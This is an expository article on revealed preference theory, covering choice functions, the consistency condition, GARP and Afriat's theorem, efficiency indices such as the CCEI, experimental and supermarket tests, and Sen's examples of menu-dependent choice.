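# Revealed preferences and the problem of inferring what an agent values from its choices

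## What it means to infer preferences from choices

Revealed preference is the idea that choices are evidence of what an agent prefers. If someone takes one thing when another was available, an observer concludes that the person ranks the first at least as high as the second. The American economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938 to study what consumers buy, and economists, political scientists and philosophers have since applied it much more widely. The idea is appealing because observers can see choices but not preferences. However, a single choice is usually consistent with several quite different states of mind.

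Suppose Ana can choose between an apple on her left and a banana on her right, and she takes the apple. She may like apples better, or she may have a habit of taking whatever is on the left. She may be politely leaving the banana for the man behind her because she knows he wants it. Perhaps she doesn't mind which fruit she gets and had to pick one, or she reached for the banana while talking to someone and took the apple by mistake. An observer who knows only that she took the apple can't tell which explanation is right. Swapping the two fruits would test for the habit, and letting Ana choose with nobody behind her would test for politeness, but indifference and error are harder to detect.

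### Terms

An *option* is a concrete thing the agent can take or do on a given occasion, such as the apple on the table. A *menu* is the set of options available on one occasion. Their order doesn't matter, so {apple, banana} and {banana, apple} are the same menu. A *choice function* is a rule giving the one option the agent takes from each menu, including menus the agent may never face. For example, it might give the apple from {apple, banana} and the pear from {banana, pear}. In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) use the example of a job applicant, whose choice function specifies the job she would take from every set of offers she might receive.

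A *choice correspondence* gives all the options the agent would be willing to take from each menu. If Ana would willingly take either the apple or the banana but not the pear, her choice correspondence gives {apple, banana} from the menu of three. This is hard to observe because people usually take only one option. Border (2012), in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, suggests that an experimenter could ask people to strike out the options they reject and count the rest as chosen, which works in a laboratory but not in a shop. He also describes eating a burrito in the cafeteria on Monday, pasta on Tuesday and sushi on Wednesday. These could be three choices from one menu, which would mean he is willing to take any of the three dishes, or a single choice of a plan for the week.

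The other terms describe how an agent ranks *outcomes*, meaning what the options lead to under some description (here, having an apple or having a banana). *Strict preference* is ranking one outcome above another, as when Ana would rather have an apple than a pear. *Indifference* is ranking two outcomes equally, so that any small improvement to one makes the agent prefer it. If Ana is indifferent between two apples, taping a cent to one makes her prefer that one. A *preferential gap* is neither ranking one outcome above the other nor ranking them equally, so that a small improvement to one need not make the agent prefer it. Border gives the example of being offered a holiday in Cork or in Ayr, where he may have no feeling that relates the two. He distinguishes this from indifference, which he takes to be a felt relation in its own right. If ten euros off the price of Ayr left him just as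 undecided, that would suggest a preferential gap.

A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes, for instance 3 for the apple, 2 for the banana and 1 for the pear. Only the order matters here, so 300, 20 and 1 would describe the same preferences.

### The inference rule and the condition behind it

Under the basic rule, the agent's choice is at least as good, by the agent's own ranking, as anything else that was available. Economists say that Ana's apple is *revealed preferred* to the banana, meaning that she chose it when the banana was available. The term is slightly misleading, because the rule allows that she is indifferent between the two. The rule also assumes that Ana ranks the fruits at all. If she has a preferential gap between them, she will still choose one, and an observer who applies the rule will wrongly infer a ranking.

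A single choice is always consistent with some preference ranking, because an observer can say that the agent ranked whatever she took at least as high as the other options. Testing whether a ranking explains her choices therefore requires comparing choices from several menus. The main condition to test is that if the agent takes an option from a large menu, she also takes it from any smaller part of that menu that contains it. In symbols, if c(A) is the option taken from menu A, and B is a part of A that contains c(A), then c(B) = c(A). Osborne and Rubinstein call this property α, and other economists call it the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

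An example with three options shows what the condition achieves. An apple, a banana and a pear give one menu of three and three menus of two, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible choice functions (menus of one leave nothing to choose). If Ana takes the apple from all three, the condition requires her to take it from {apple, banana} and {apple, pear} too. She can take either fruit from {banana, pear}, so two choice functions are possible. The same holds if she takes the banana or the pear from all three, so six of the 24 choice functions meet the condition. There are also six ways to rank three fruits without ties, and each of the six choice functions matches a different ranking. The fruit Ana takes from all three is at the top of her ranking, and the fruit she takes from the remaining pair is second.

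Conversely, anyone who always takes the top-ranked option must meet the condition, since an option that ranks above everything else on a large menu also does so on any smaller menu that includes it. So a ranking represents a choice function exactly when the function meets the condition, and the other 18 functions fit no ranking. The argument extends to any finite number of options. We can find the ranking by recording what the agent takes from the full menu, removing that option, and repeating until none are left. Assigning the options descending numbers in that order gives a utility function.

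Someone who takes the apple from {apple, banana, pear} but the banana from {apple, banana} breaks the condition. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, point out that the order in which this person makes decisions affects the result. If he sees all three fruits at once, he takes the apple. If he is first asked whether he wants the pear and declines, he then chooses between the other two and takes the banana.

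Choices can satisfy the condition even when no ranking fits them. For example, a person might choose an apple over a banana, the banana over a pear, and the pear over the apple. A ranking that fit these choices would have to be circular, but the choices don't violate the condition because none of the three menus lies inside another. Border uses a similar case to make this point. Offering all three fruits together would reveal the problem, since the person has rejected each fruit in one of the pairs. The condition is therefore equivalent to the existence of a ranking only when we know what the agent chooses from menus of three as well as menus of two. Observers outside a laboratory seldom know this, and for purchases economists use other tests based on prices and budgets.

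Osborne and Rubinstein say a ranking fits an agent's choices only if the option taken from each menu is the *unique* best one there. They note that if it only had to be *a* best option, a ranking that ranks all options equally would fit all 24 choice functions, including the circular one. An observer who wants the theory to rule anything out must therefore assume that the agent is never indifferent, or else find out every option the agent would be willing to take.

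When we know every option an agent is willing to take from each menu (its choice correspondence), the consistency condition becomes the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. If two options both appear on menus A and B, and the agent is willing to take the first from A and the second from B, it must also be willing to take the first from B. Suppose Ana would take either fruit from {apple, banana}. If a pear is added and she would still take the banana, the axiom requires that she would still take the apple too. Rubinstein and Salant state the general result that a ranking with ties allowed represents a choice correspondence exactly when the correspondence satisfies the weak axiom. If the agent is only ever willing to take one option from each menu, the axiom reduces to the original consistency condition.

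One argument for expecting people to be consistent in this way is that inconsistency can lose them money. Give the person with circular choices an apple, and he will pay a dollar to exchange it for a pear, another dollar to exchange the pear for a banana, and a third to get the apple back. Osborne and Rubinstein show that a scheme of this kind works against any violation of the condition, but they note that it depends on the victim not noticing, and they let the reader decide whether the argument is persuasive. At most, it gives an agent a reason to be consistent, which isn't evidence that a particular agent is.

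A consistent ranking also need not be sensible. Border imagines someone with a great fear of odd numbers who prefers $2 to $1,001 and $1,001 to $1. That person's choices still meet the consistency condition.

### Samuelson's motive, and two uses of the method

Nineteenth-century economists explained purchases by utility, which they understood as a quantity of pleasure or satisfaction. By the 1930s most of the theory relied only on which bundles of goods a consumer considers equally good and at what rate the consumer would trade one good for another. In his 1938 paper Samuelson argued that this change did not go far enough. If we cannot learn how utility behaves through introspection, many will say that we cannot learn those rates of trade that way either. And if the only reason to believe in a certain pattern of rates is that it yields plausible purchases, using that pattern to explain the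 purchases is circular.

Paul Samuelson proposed to "start anew in direct attack upon the problem" (quoted in Bossert and Suzumura, 2009, *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*). He replaced utility with the single hypothesis that a consumer who selects one batch of goods over another does not also select the second over the first. From this he derived almost all of the older theory's conclusions about demand. The economist Ian Little went further in 1949, arguing that if behaviour is consistent, it must be possible to explain it without reference to anything but behaviour.

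Historians disagree about how far Samuelson meant to free economics from utility. Moscati argues in *Not a behaviorist* (2019) that Samuelson's reputation as a young man bent on doing so is misleading, and that from about mid-1938 he advocated ordinal utility, which ranks options without measuring how much each is valued. Hands says in *The Road to Rationalization* that the exact relationship between revealed preference and ordinal utility theory is still contested.

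Some of the confusion arises because people use the method for two different purposes. One is to summarise and predict behaviour. In his Nobel lecture, Samuelson compared this with physics, where it helps to say that a ball rolls down a slope *as if* to minimise a certain quantity, because the description leads to predictable regularities. The description doesn't imply that the ball wants anything. Used this way, a preference ranking is only a compact record of choices, and it is a good one if it correctly predicts the next choice.

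The other job is to find out what the agent cares about. Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson* says Samuelson wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left the consumer better off. That requires much more than successful forecasting. Border thinks preferences matter mainly because people use them to judge policies and institutions. He acknowledges a complication raised by Camerer, Loewenstein and Prelec, who distinguish wanting from liking. A person can want a thing and get no pleasure from it. If choices reflect wanting, giving people what they choose may not leave them better off.

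### Behavioural and mental preferences

Rubinstein and Salant provide terms for stating what this more ambitious use assumes. They describe a decision maker by three elements. The first is the objects as the agent perceives them, which may differ from how an observer would describe them. For example, one person sees a red triangle as a triangle and another sees it as a red thing. The second is the agent's *mental preferences*, its actual attitudes towards those objects. These can include attitudes to matters the agent never gets to decide, such as which season is nicest or what to do if made emperor of Rome. The third is the agent's choices. If these are consistent, they fit a ranking, which Rubinstein and Salant call the agent's *behavioural preferences*.

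The standard approach in economics assumes that the agent correctly identifies the options on the menu, that some ranking fits the agent's choices, and that this ranking is the same as the agent's mental preferences. The consistency condition tests only whether a ranking fits. Whether the behavioural ranking is also the mental one is a separate matter, and no amount of consistency settles it. (Whether preferences are mental states in the first place is itself in dispute.)

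Rubinstein and Salant imagine a person who has a clear sense of what makes him happy, and whose happiness we can even measure, but who always chooses the option that makes him least happy. He might have a mental disorder, or follow a rule of thumb unrelated to his desires. Because his choices are perfectly consistent, a ranking fits them and would correctly predict his next choice, but it is the reverse of his mental ranking. They call the example extreme, but it shows that we can predict someone's choices perfectly and still be completely wrong about what he values.

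Agents can also have mental preferences that their available choices cannot reveal. For example, suppose two friends must each go to café A or café B without consulting each other. Both like meeting at A best, meeting at B less, and missing each other least. One of them goes to whichever café she expects her friend to choose. Her choices show that she would rather meet him than miss him, but not that she prefers meeting at A, because she does not control where he goes. To learn that, an observer would have to offer her a different choice, such as naming the café for both of them.

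If the standard assumption holds, an observer who sees Ana take the apple may conclude that she ranks it at least as high as the banana, which allows for indifference. The other explanations each deny part of the assumption. If she always takes the left-hand fruit, she may be choosing between positions rather than fruits. If she is being polite, she prefers to have the apple and leave the banana for the man behind her, and she might take the banana if he were not there. If she picked up the wrong fruit, her choice is the opposite of her mental preference, and the observer cannot tell this from the choice alone.

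## A shopper's purchases: when choices fit a utility function

Nobody knows what a shopper would choose from every menu, but prices partly make up for this. Suppose apples cost 2 each and bananas cost 1, and Ana buys four apples and one banana for 9. Her menu included every other combination costing 9 or less. We can therefore use this one purchase to compare the *bundle* (a quantity of each good) she chose with many others.

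### Comparing bundles by their cost

A bundle is *directly revealed preferred* to another if the shopper bought it when the other would have cost no more. If the other would have cost less, the first is *strictly* directly revealed preferred. The strict version relies on the assumption that the shopper could always improve a bundle slightly by spending a little more. If she passes over a cheaper bundle, she could have bought it and used the change to improve it, so the bundle she bought must be better. If the two cost the same, she may be indifferent.

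These comparisons also form chains. If Ana buys x when she can afford y, and on another day buys y when she can afford z, then x is *revealed preferred* to z, even if z was too expensive on the first day. This assumes her ranking is the same on both days.

The *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference*, or GARP, requires that if x is revealed preferred to y, directly or through a chain, then y is not strictly directly revealed preferred to x. The older *strong axiom* requires that if x is revealed preferred to a different bundle y, then y is not directly revealed preferred to x, even when the two cost the same. Suppose apples and bananas always cost 1 each. Ana buys two apples and a banana one day and one apple and two bananas the next, so both bundles cost 3 on both days. Her purchases violate the strong axiom but satisfy GARP, because she may be indifferent between the two bundles.

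Here are two pairs of purchases, with apples listed first, so that (4, 1) means four apples and one banana.

| | Prices | Bundle bought | Its cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | (2, 1) | (4, 1) | 9 | 6 |
| | (1, 2) | (1, 4) | 9 | 6 |
| Second pair | (2, 1) | (1, 4) | 6 | 9 |
| | (1, 2) | (4, 1) | 6 | 9 |

In the first pair, Ana twice rejects a bundle that would have saved her 3. Each bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the other, which violates GARP, so no ranking of the two bundles fits both purchases. The second pair swaps the purchases, so she can never afford the bundle she leaves behind. Her purchases are now consistent, but we can't tell from them which bundle she likes better. To find out, we would need to see her choose when she can afford both. If each fruit cost 1, for instance, both bundles would cost 5, and buying (4, 1) would reveal that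 she ranks it at least as high as (1, 4).

With only two goods, we don't need to check the longer chains. *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) cites an old result that any violation of GARP then includes two purchases that contradict each other directly. This is not true with three goods. Suppose Ana buys one fruit a day. On Monday an apple costs 2, a banana 1 and a pear 3, and she buys the apple. On Tuesday the prices are 3, 2 and 1, and she buys the banana. On Wednesday they are 1, 3 and 2, and she buys the pear. No two of these purchases contradict each other, because on each day one of the other fruits is too expensive. But together they reveal that she prefers the apple to the banana, the banana to the pear, and the pear to the apple.

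### Afriat's theorem

A utility function fits a set of purchases if each bundle the shopper bought has at least as much utility as any other she could have afforded at the time. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that GARP is exactly the condition for such a function to exist. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, state the theorem as an equivalence between three claims about any finite set of purchases:

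1. The purchases satisfy GARP.
2. There are numbers Uₜ and λₜ, one of each for every purchase t, with every λₜ above zero, such that Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ) for every pair of purchases s and t.
3. Some continuous, increasing and concave utility function fits the purchases.

The bundle bought on occasion t is xₜ, and pₜ·xₛ is what bundle xₛ would have cost at the prices on that occasion. We can think of Uₜ as the utility of xₜ and λₜ as the value of an extra unit of money on that occasion. If another bundle would have cost 3 more than the shopper spent, it can be better than the one she bought by at most 3λₜ. If it would have cost 3 less, it must be worse by at least 3λₜ. *Concave* means, roughly, that the benefit of adding more of the same things never grows as she gets more of them.

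If Ana always buys the bundle with the highest utility she can afford, her choices must satisfy GARP. Each step along a chain of revealed preferences leads to a bundle with the same utility or less, and a strict step leads to one with less. If a chain with a strict step returned to its starting point, the starting bundle would have less utility than itself, which is impossible.

We can prove the converse in the simple case where no other bundle ever costs exactly what she spent. GARP then rules out circles, so at least one bundle has no other revealed preferred to it. We put that bundle first, remove it, and repeat until all the purchases are in order. We then choose the numbers from the top down, giving each new bundle a U low enough to satisfy the inequalities at the prices of all the purchases above it. At the new bundle's own prices, every bundle above it would have cost more than she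 spent, because the ordering leaves no bundle revealed preferred to one above it. A large enough λ therefore satisfies the remaining inequalities too.

We can use these numbers to define the utility of any bundle x as the smallest value of Uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·x − pₜ·xₜ) across all purchases t. Each expression rises at a constant rate as the quantities grow, so the smallest of them is increasing and concave. The inequalities ensure that the bundle Ana bought in purchase t has utility Uₜ. Any other bundle she could have afforded that day has utility Uₜ or less, because the bracket for that purchase is zero or negative, so she bought the best bundle she could afford.

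For the first pair in the table, the inequalities are U₂ ≤ U₁ − 3λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − 3λ₂. Together they require each bundle to have less utility than the other, which is impossible.

The theorem also shows that some assumptions about utility can be added without ruling out any more patterns of purchases. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), which proposes using such tests on language models, notes that if the purchases fit any utility function in which some small change to a bundle always improves it, they also fit an increasing, concave one. So no finite record of purchases from budgets like these could show that Ana's utility function isn't concave.

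### How far the purchases are from consistent

A set of purchases either satisfies GARP or violates it, and a single inconsistent purchase among fifty is enough for a violation. Economists therefore usually report Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index*, or CCEI. To calculate it, they multiply every amount the shopper spent by a number e between 0 and 1, and count the bundle she bought as revealed preferred only to bundles that cost no more than this reduced amount. The CCEI is the upper limit of the values of e at which the purchases satisfy GARP. A value of 1 normally means that they satisfy it without any reduction.

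In the first pair, Ana spent 9 each time and the other bundle would have cost 6. When e is 2/3, the reduced budget is 6, so neither comparison is strict and the contradiction disappears. The contradiction remains at any higher value of e, so her CCEI is 2/3.

The usual reading is that she wastes up to a third of her money. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), a study of choice under uncertainty, still uses this reading and describes one minus the CCEI as the most that a subject wastes from each budget. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste means spending more than necessary for the same benefit, and that nobody has said what the benefit is. It can't be utility, because no utility function fits the choices.

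Perhaps the benefit is just the bundles themselves. Echenique tests this idea with an example in which a consumer spends 1 on each of two occasions, and the other bundle would have cost 0.5 on the first and 0.8 on the second. The CCEI is 0.8. Buying both bundles at the second set of prices would have cost 1.8 instead of 2, and the saving of 0.2 seems to match the gap between the CCEI and 1. But buying each bundle on the other occasion would have cost only 1.3 in total, a saving of 35 per cent. In Ana's case, swapping the bundles would have cost 12 instead of 18, which does save exactly a third, but only because her two purchases mirror each other.

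Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, defend the index by interpreting it more carefully. For Ana, it means that under any well-behaved utility function, she could have reached the same utility for about a third less on at least one occasion, and that under some utility function she could never have saved appreciably more than that. Echenique recommends this wording, so the two sides agree on what the index means, and he objects to the looser talk of waste. Even under the careful interpretation, the index covers only one kind of inefficiency. Polisson and Quah describe someone who buys (1, 1) when both goods cost 1 and (2, 2) when both cost 2. He could have saved money by buying the larger bundle when prices were low, yet his purchases satisfy GARP. They think his purchases should satisfy it, because he may want more food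 during a festival even if food is expensive then.

Echenique's other objection is harder to answer. Researchers use the CCEI to compare how rational people are, and he gives an example where this goes wrong. Alice and Bob each have two sets of tastes. With one they spend 10 per cent of their money on the first good and 90 per cent on the second, and with the other they do the reverse. Over ten periods Alice changes tastes only in the last, while Bob changes every time. Both have a CCEI of 0.8, because one pair of conflicting purchases is enough to determine it. The Houtman–Maks index, which is the largest share of a person's choices that are consistent with one another, is 90 per cent for Alice and 50 per cent for Bob.

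A *money-pump index* instead measures how much money a trader could make from the inconsistency. The trader buys each bundle on the day it costs 6 and sells it to Ana on the day she pays 9 for it. He makes 3 + 3 = 6, which is one third of her total spending of 18. In Echenique's example the same calculation gives 35 per cent. Echenique, who helped devise the index, prefers it partly because it has a plain monetary meaning. Andrews adds that money-pump indices are above zero exactly when GARP fails, whereas the CCEI can equal 1 despite a violation. This happens if the two bundles in one of the circle's comparisons cost exactly the same, because any reduction in the budget, however small, then removes that comparison. But a money-pump index can jump when a purchase changes only slightly.

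### Tests on shoppers and experimental subjects

We learn little from a shopper passing GARP if almost anyone would pass. Suppose someone faces Ana's two budgets of 9 and picks a point on each at random. To violate GARP, she must pick a bundle at the first prices that would have been cheaper at the second, and a bundle at the second prices that would have been cheaper at the first. This happens if she buys more than three apples at the first prices and more than three bananas at the second. She can afford at most 4.5 apples at the first prices and 4.5 bananas at the second, so the chance is one third each time and one ninth for both. Random purchases therefore pass eight times out of nine.

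The test gets harder to pass with more purchases and easier with more goods. Crawford and Tian simulated random spending at prices modelled on grocery data from 2,100 households in the Denver area. With ten purchases of nine goods, over 90 per cent of the simulated shoppers satisfied GARP. With 20 goods, about 95 per cent passed even after 50 purchases. To violate GARP, a shopper has to concentrate her spending on goods that are relatively cheap at some other set of prices. Shoppers who choose at random among many goods usually spread their spending too thinly to do that.

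Most experiments therefore use two goods. For *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain. In each of 22 rounds, a customer divided 100 tokens between two accounts with different exchange rates into cash, knowing that only one account would pay out and that both were equally likely. Money in each account is therefore a separate good with its own price. The choices of 28.2 per cent of customers satisfied GARP exactly, and the average CCEI was 0.941. When the researchers simulated random choices, only 1.5 per cent of the CCEI scores were above 0.9, so the test had plenty of power.

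The researchers also tested the same people's monthly purchases of meat and vegetables, using 24 months of shopping records. Of these shoppers, 15.5 per cent satisfied GARP exactly, and the average CCEI was 0.946, almost the same as in the experiment. For comparison, they simulated random spending at the prices each customer had faced, and only 6.2 per cent of the simulated scores were above 0.9.

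A tougher comparison keeps the way a person divided her money on each occasion but shuffles these divisions among the budgets. At the usual 5 per cent level of significance, 77 per cent of the customers scored better than their shuffled choices in the experiment, but only 23 per cent did in the supermarket. A CCEI of 0.946 in the supermarket is therefore much weaker evidence of a stable ranking than 0.941 in the experiment. The remaining customers weren't necessarily shopping at random, though. Someone who spends exactly 60 per cent on meat every month fits a utility function perfectly, but shuffling her months changes nothing, so she can't score better than her shuffled choices.

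Chen and colleagues also found virtually no correlation between customers' scores in the experiment and in the supermarket on any of the four indices they used. This matters because some economists treat the score as a measure of how well someone makes decisions. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) gave 25 similar problems to 1,182 Dutch adults. People whose choices were one standard deviation more consistent had 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, even after adjusting for income and education. Choi and colleagues concluded that the experiment captures an ability that people use in many areas of life. If so, scores in the experiment should be related to how consistently people buy food, but the Chinese data show almost no relationship. Nitsch et al. (2022) also draw a "sobering picture" of current attempts to measure rationality.

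### What a consistent record leaves open

Even purchases that satisfy GARP exactly usually fit many utility functions, which can rank the same bundles differently. For the second pair in the table, the inequalities are U₁ ≤ U₂ + 3λ₂ and U₂ ≤ U₁ + 3λ₁. If both λs are 1, they hold whenever U₁ and U₂ differ by at most 3. We can give (1, 4) a utility of 2 and (4, 1) a utility of 0, or the other way round, or make them equal, and Afriat's method will produce an increasing, concave function that fits both purchases. So if the prices change from (2, 1) to (1, 2), we can't say whether Ana is better off, although Samuelson wanted revealed preference to answer that sort of question. Further purchases narrow the range of possible utility functions only if she can afford bundles that the earlier purchases left unranked.

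The test also assumes that only the quantities of the goods matter to the shopper. In the first pair, Ana buys four of the more expensive fruit and one of the cheaper fruit each time. She may be confused, but she may also take a high price as a sign of quality, or want to impress her guests. In that case she has the same aim on both days, and the contradiction appears only because the test records her purchases as apples and bananas. Choi and colleagues point out more generally that utility may depend on a factor the experimenter doesn't observe. The choices still satisfy GARP if that factor stays fixed, but they may violate it if the factor varies, even though the person makes no mistake.

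Describing the goods only by quantity can also make the test too lenient. Dembo and colleagues gave their subjects 50 problems with three accounts, each equally likely to pay out. Of the subjects, 16.1 per cent satisfied GARP exactly and 63.1 per cent had a CCEI above 0.95. But GARP treats the three accounts as different goods, so it allows someone to prefer money in one of them for no reason. Because all three are equally likely to pay, a subject who puts more into an expensive account than into a cheap one could swap the two amounts, face the same chances, and have money left over. When the researchers also required that subjects never accept a worse gamble of this kind, only 28.0 per cent still scored above 0.95, and nobody met the requirement exactly.

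Another difficulty is that shop records cover only part of what people buy, so Chen and colleagues had to assume that a customer's ranking of combinations of meat and vegetables doesn't depend on anything else she consumes. If she buys more meat in the months when she eats less fish, her purchases of meat and vegetables may look inconsistent even though a single utility function fits everything she buys.

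## The last apple in the bowl: choices that depend on what else is offered

A shopper's purchases can look inconsistent because the record leaves out some of what she buys. Choices can also look inconsistent because of an option the person doesn't take. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen describes a dinner guest who can take the last apple in the fruit basket or have nothing. The apple looks nice, but she wants to behave decently, so she has nothing. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one.

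Let x be having nothing, y be one apple and z be the other apple. She chooses x from {x, y} but y from {x, y, z}. This violates the consistency condition, which requires her to choose y from {x, y} if she chooses it from the larger menu. No ranking of the three options fits both choices, because x would have to rank above y to explain the first and below y to explain the second.

Few people would call the guest irrational, though. She has a rule against taking the last piece of fruit, and it applies to only one of the two menus. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) uses the same pattern to show how choices can raise doubts about someone's rationality. A diner offered apple pie or brownies picks the pie, but switches to brownies when he hears that there is also chocolate mousse. His choices seem odd only because it is hard to think of a reason for them.

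### Menus that carry information

In Sen's second example, a distant acquaintance invites someone to tea. If the only alternative is staying at home, she accepts. If the acquaintance offers her a choice of tea or cocaine, she stays at home. This also breaks the condition, because she chooses home from {tea, cocaine, home} but not from {tea, home}.

Bossert and Suzumura's *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (2008) shows that a single ranking of outcomes can explain both choices. Suppose she ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as tea in a drug-free house, staying at home, tea in a house where people take cocaine, and taking cocaine. When the acquaintance mentions only tea, she doesn't know whether people take cocaine there, and she may think the visit worth the risk. When the acquaintance also offers cocaine, she learns that they do. Accepting tea would now lead to her third-best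 outcome, so she stays at home. Her ranking stays the same, and only her beliefs about what tea would lead to change.

Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had published a similar example in 1957. A customer in an unfamiliar restaurant can have steak or fish and orders fish. The waiter then says that frog's legs and fried snails are also available, and the customer switches to steak. He prefers steak to fish if the cook is good, and in his experience only good restaurants serve snails and frog's legs.

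Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, distinguish these two cases from the apple. The diner cares about the quality of the steak, which we can describe without mentioning the menu. The menu only gives him evidence about it. The guest cares about not taking the last apple, which we can't describe without saying what else is in the basket. They call cases like the steak menu-dependent information and cases like the apple menu-dependent criteria.

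The difference suggests a way to distinguish the two cases. If the diner had learned from a friend that the cook was good, he should have ordered steak from the short menu too. No comparable fact about apples would free the guest to take the last one.

Choices can depend on the menu for reasons other than manners. In another of Luce and Raiffa's examples, an arbitrator is settling a dispute between two people and considers how far each falls short of the most they could have got. Suppose some settlements become unavailable, and his original choice would now give one party the most they could still get, while the other still falls short. He then chooses a different settlement, although the original is still available. Protest can have a similar effect. Someone might choose the government's newspaper when several papers are on sale, but refuse to read it once the government has banned the rest.

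### Sen's argument against internal consistency

Sen concludes from such cases that the idea of internal consistency is "essentially confused". In his view, we can't tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms. He defended the same position in a later chapter, *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*

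Bhattacharyya and colleagues set out his reasoning in three steps. The guest's choices break the condition when we describe her options only as pieces of fruit. Once we know that she also cares about manners, those choices no longer seem irrational. So whether breaking the condition is a sign of irrationality depends on what we know about her aims, which we can't learn from her choices alone.

If Sen is right, satisfying the condition doesn't show that someone is coherent either. Suppose a second guest has the same rule about last apples but takes y from both menus. Her choices fit a ranking even though she has broken her own rule.

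### Two replies

Bossert and Suzumura accept the apple example but think the standard theory can accommodate it. They represent a norm as a list of pairs, each consisting of a menu and an option the agent must not take from it. The guest's norm is a single pair, which forbids taking y from the menu {x, y}. Her choices are rational given the norm if some ranking puts whatever she takes at least as high as every *permitted* option on the same menu.

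On the menu {x, y}, the norm permits only x, having nothing, so her choice of x doesn't show how she ranks it against the apple y. The norm permits everything on {x, y, z}, so her choice of y shows that she ranks that apple at least as high as the other apple, z, and as having nothing. A ranking with y first, z second and x last therefore fits both choices.

The observer must know the norm beforehand for the method to work. Bossert and Suzumura place almost no restriction on the list, except that it must leave at least one permitted option on each menu. So an observer who wrote the list after seeing the choices could make any choices look rational by declaring that every option the agent passed over was forbidden.

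Bhattacharyya and colleagues also object that the method assumes people never break the norms they care about. Someone who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years may take the last mango at a party, although he would leave the last pear. He cares about manners in both cases, but he wants the mango more than he wants to be polite. The method also fits the arbitrator's case poorly, because his concern about disappointment counts against some settlements without ruling any out.

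An observer can instead restore consistency by treating "the last apple" as a different option from "one of two apples", but that too requires knowing that the guest cares about the difference. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore think these reformulations, including their own, do not refute Sen's point. Bossert and Suzumura present theirs as a way to connect his criticism with the standard theory. The two sides agree about the mathematics but disagree about whether a theory that needs outside information about norms counts as an answer to Sen, who said such information was necessary.

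A violation shows that the observer has not described the options in the way that matters to the agent, that the agent does not choose consistently among options described that way, or both. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also warn against always blaming the description, as if every violation had a hidden reason behind it, because people do sometimes choose incoherently.

It would help to see what the guest does alone in the kitchen with one apple. If she takes it, manners are a good explanation of what she did at the table. If she leaves it, she may be following a rule even in private, or the second apple may have mattered for some other reason.

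### Discarding options before choosing

Some people may break the condition because of how they simplify a decision. Rubinstein and Salant discuss a two-stage procedure that Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti also studied. The agent first discards any option that is *dominated*, meaning that another option on the menu beats it by some simple test. She then takes the best of the rest. In Rubinstein and Salant's example, someone choosing a resort first discards any that has fewer stars and a higher price than another.

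Their abstract example has three options, a, b and c, where b dominates c. In a concrete version, resort a has three stars and costs 80 a night, b has five stars and costs 120, and c has four stars and costs 150. Only b dominates another resort, since a is the cheapest but has the fewest stars. In the second stage Ana compares locations, and c's is best, a's is next and b's is worst.

| Menu | First stage | Second stage | Ana takes |
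|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | b removes c | a beats b | a |
| {a, b} | nothing removed | a beats b | a |
| {a, c} | nothing removed | c beats a | c |
| {b, c} | b removes c | only b is left | b |

She takes a from the full menu but c from {a, c}, which breaks the condition. She takes a from the full menu only because b has already removed c. An observer who saw only that choice and applied the usual rule would wrongly conclude that she ranks a at least as high as c.

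Ana's choices still contain information about how she decides. Suppose that adding a new option to a menu makes her give up what she took before, and that she doesn't take the new option either. Under this procedure, the new option must dominate the old choice. Otherwise the old choice would have reached the second stage, where it had already beaten all its earlier rivals, and only the new option could have beaten it. In the example, she takes c from {a, c} but takes a when b is added, so b dominates c. No other comparison in the table reveals any dominance.

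Rubinstein and Salant recover the second ranking from the two-option menus, which gives a above b, b above c and c above a. This ranking is circular, but that isn't a problem because Ana never compares b and c in the second stage. For the same reason, we can't recover how she would compare them on location. She takes b from {b, c} because it has more stars and costs less, and the table would be the same whichever had the better location.

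The procedure also has a testable consequence, which Rubinstein and Salant call *exclusion consistency*. If adding an option to a menu makes the agent switch from her previous choice to something other than the new option, she will never make that previous choice from a menu that includes the new option. They prove that a choice function satisfies this condition exactly when some version of the two-stage procedure produces it. With three options, 12 of the 24 possible choice functions satisfy it. These are the six that fit an ordinary ranking and the six in which the choices from menus of two are circular, so someone with circular choices between fruits could be using this procedure.

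The same test separates the procedure from the earlier examples. In each of those examples, adding an option makes the agent switch from her original choice to another option that was already available.

| Example | First choice | Added option | New choice | What the procedure predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | nothing | second apple | first apple | takes the second apple over nothing |
| Tea | tea | cocaine | home | takes cocaine over tea |
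| Restaurant | fish | snails | steak | takes snails over fish |

All three predictions look wrong. The guest would leave the second apple if it were the only one, the visitor would rather have tea than cocaine, and the diner, if he orders snails at all, has given no sign of preferring them to fish. One more choice between two options could therefore rule out the procedure in each case, but it wouldn't tell us which norm or belief was responsible for the person's choices.

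### The decoy effect

Experimenters and marketers have studied a kind of menu dependence that is harder to defend as good sense. In the *decoy effect*, also called the attraction effect, people choose between two options that each have an advantage, such as a cheap hotel and a comfortable one. Adding a *decoy*, which resembles one of these options but is worse than it, makes people more likely to choose the option it resembles. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2022) traces the finding to work by Huber and colleagues in 1982.

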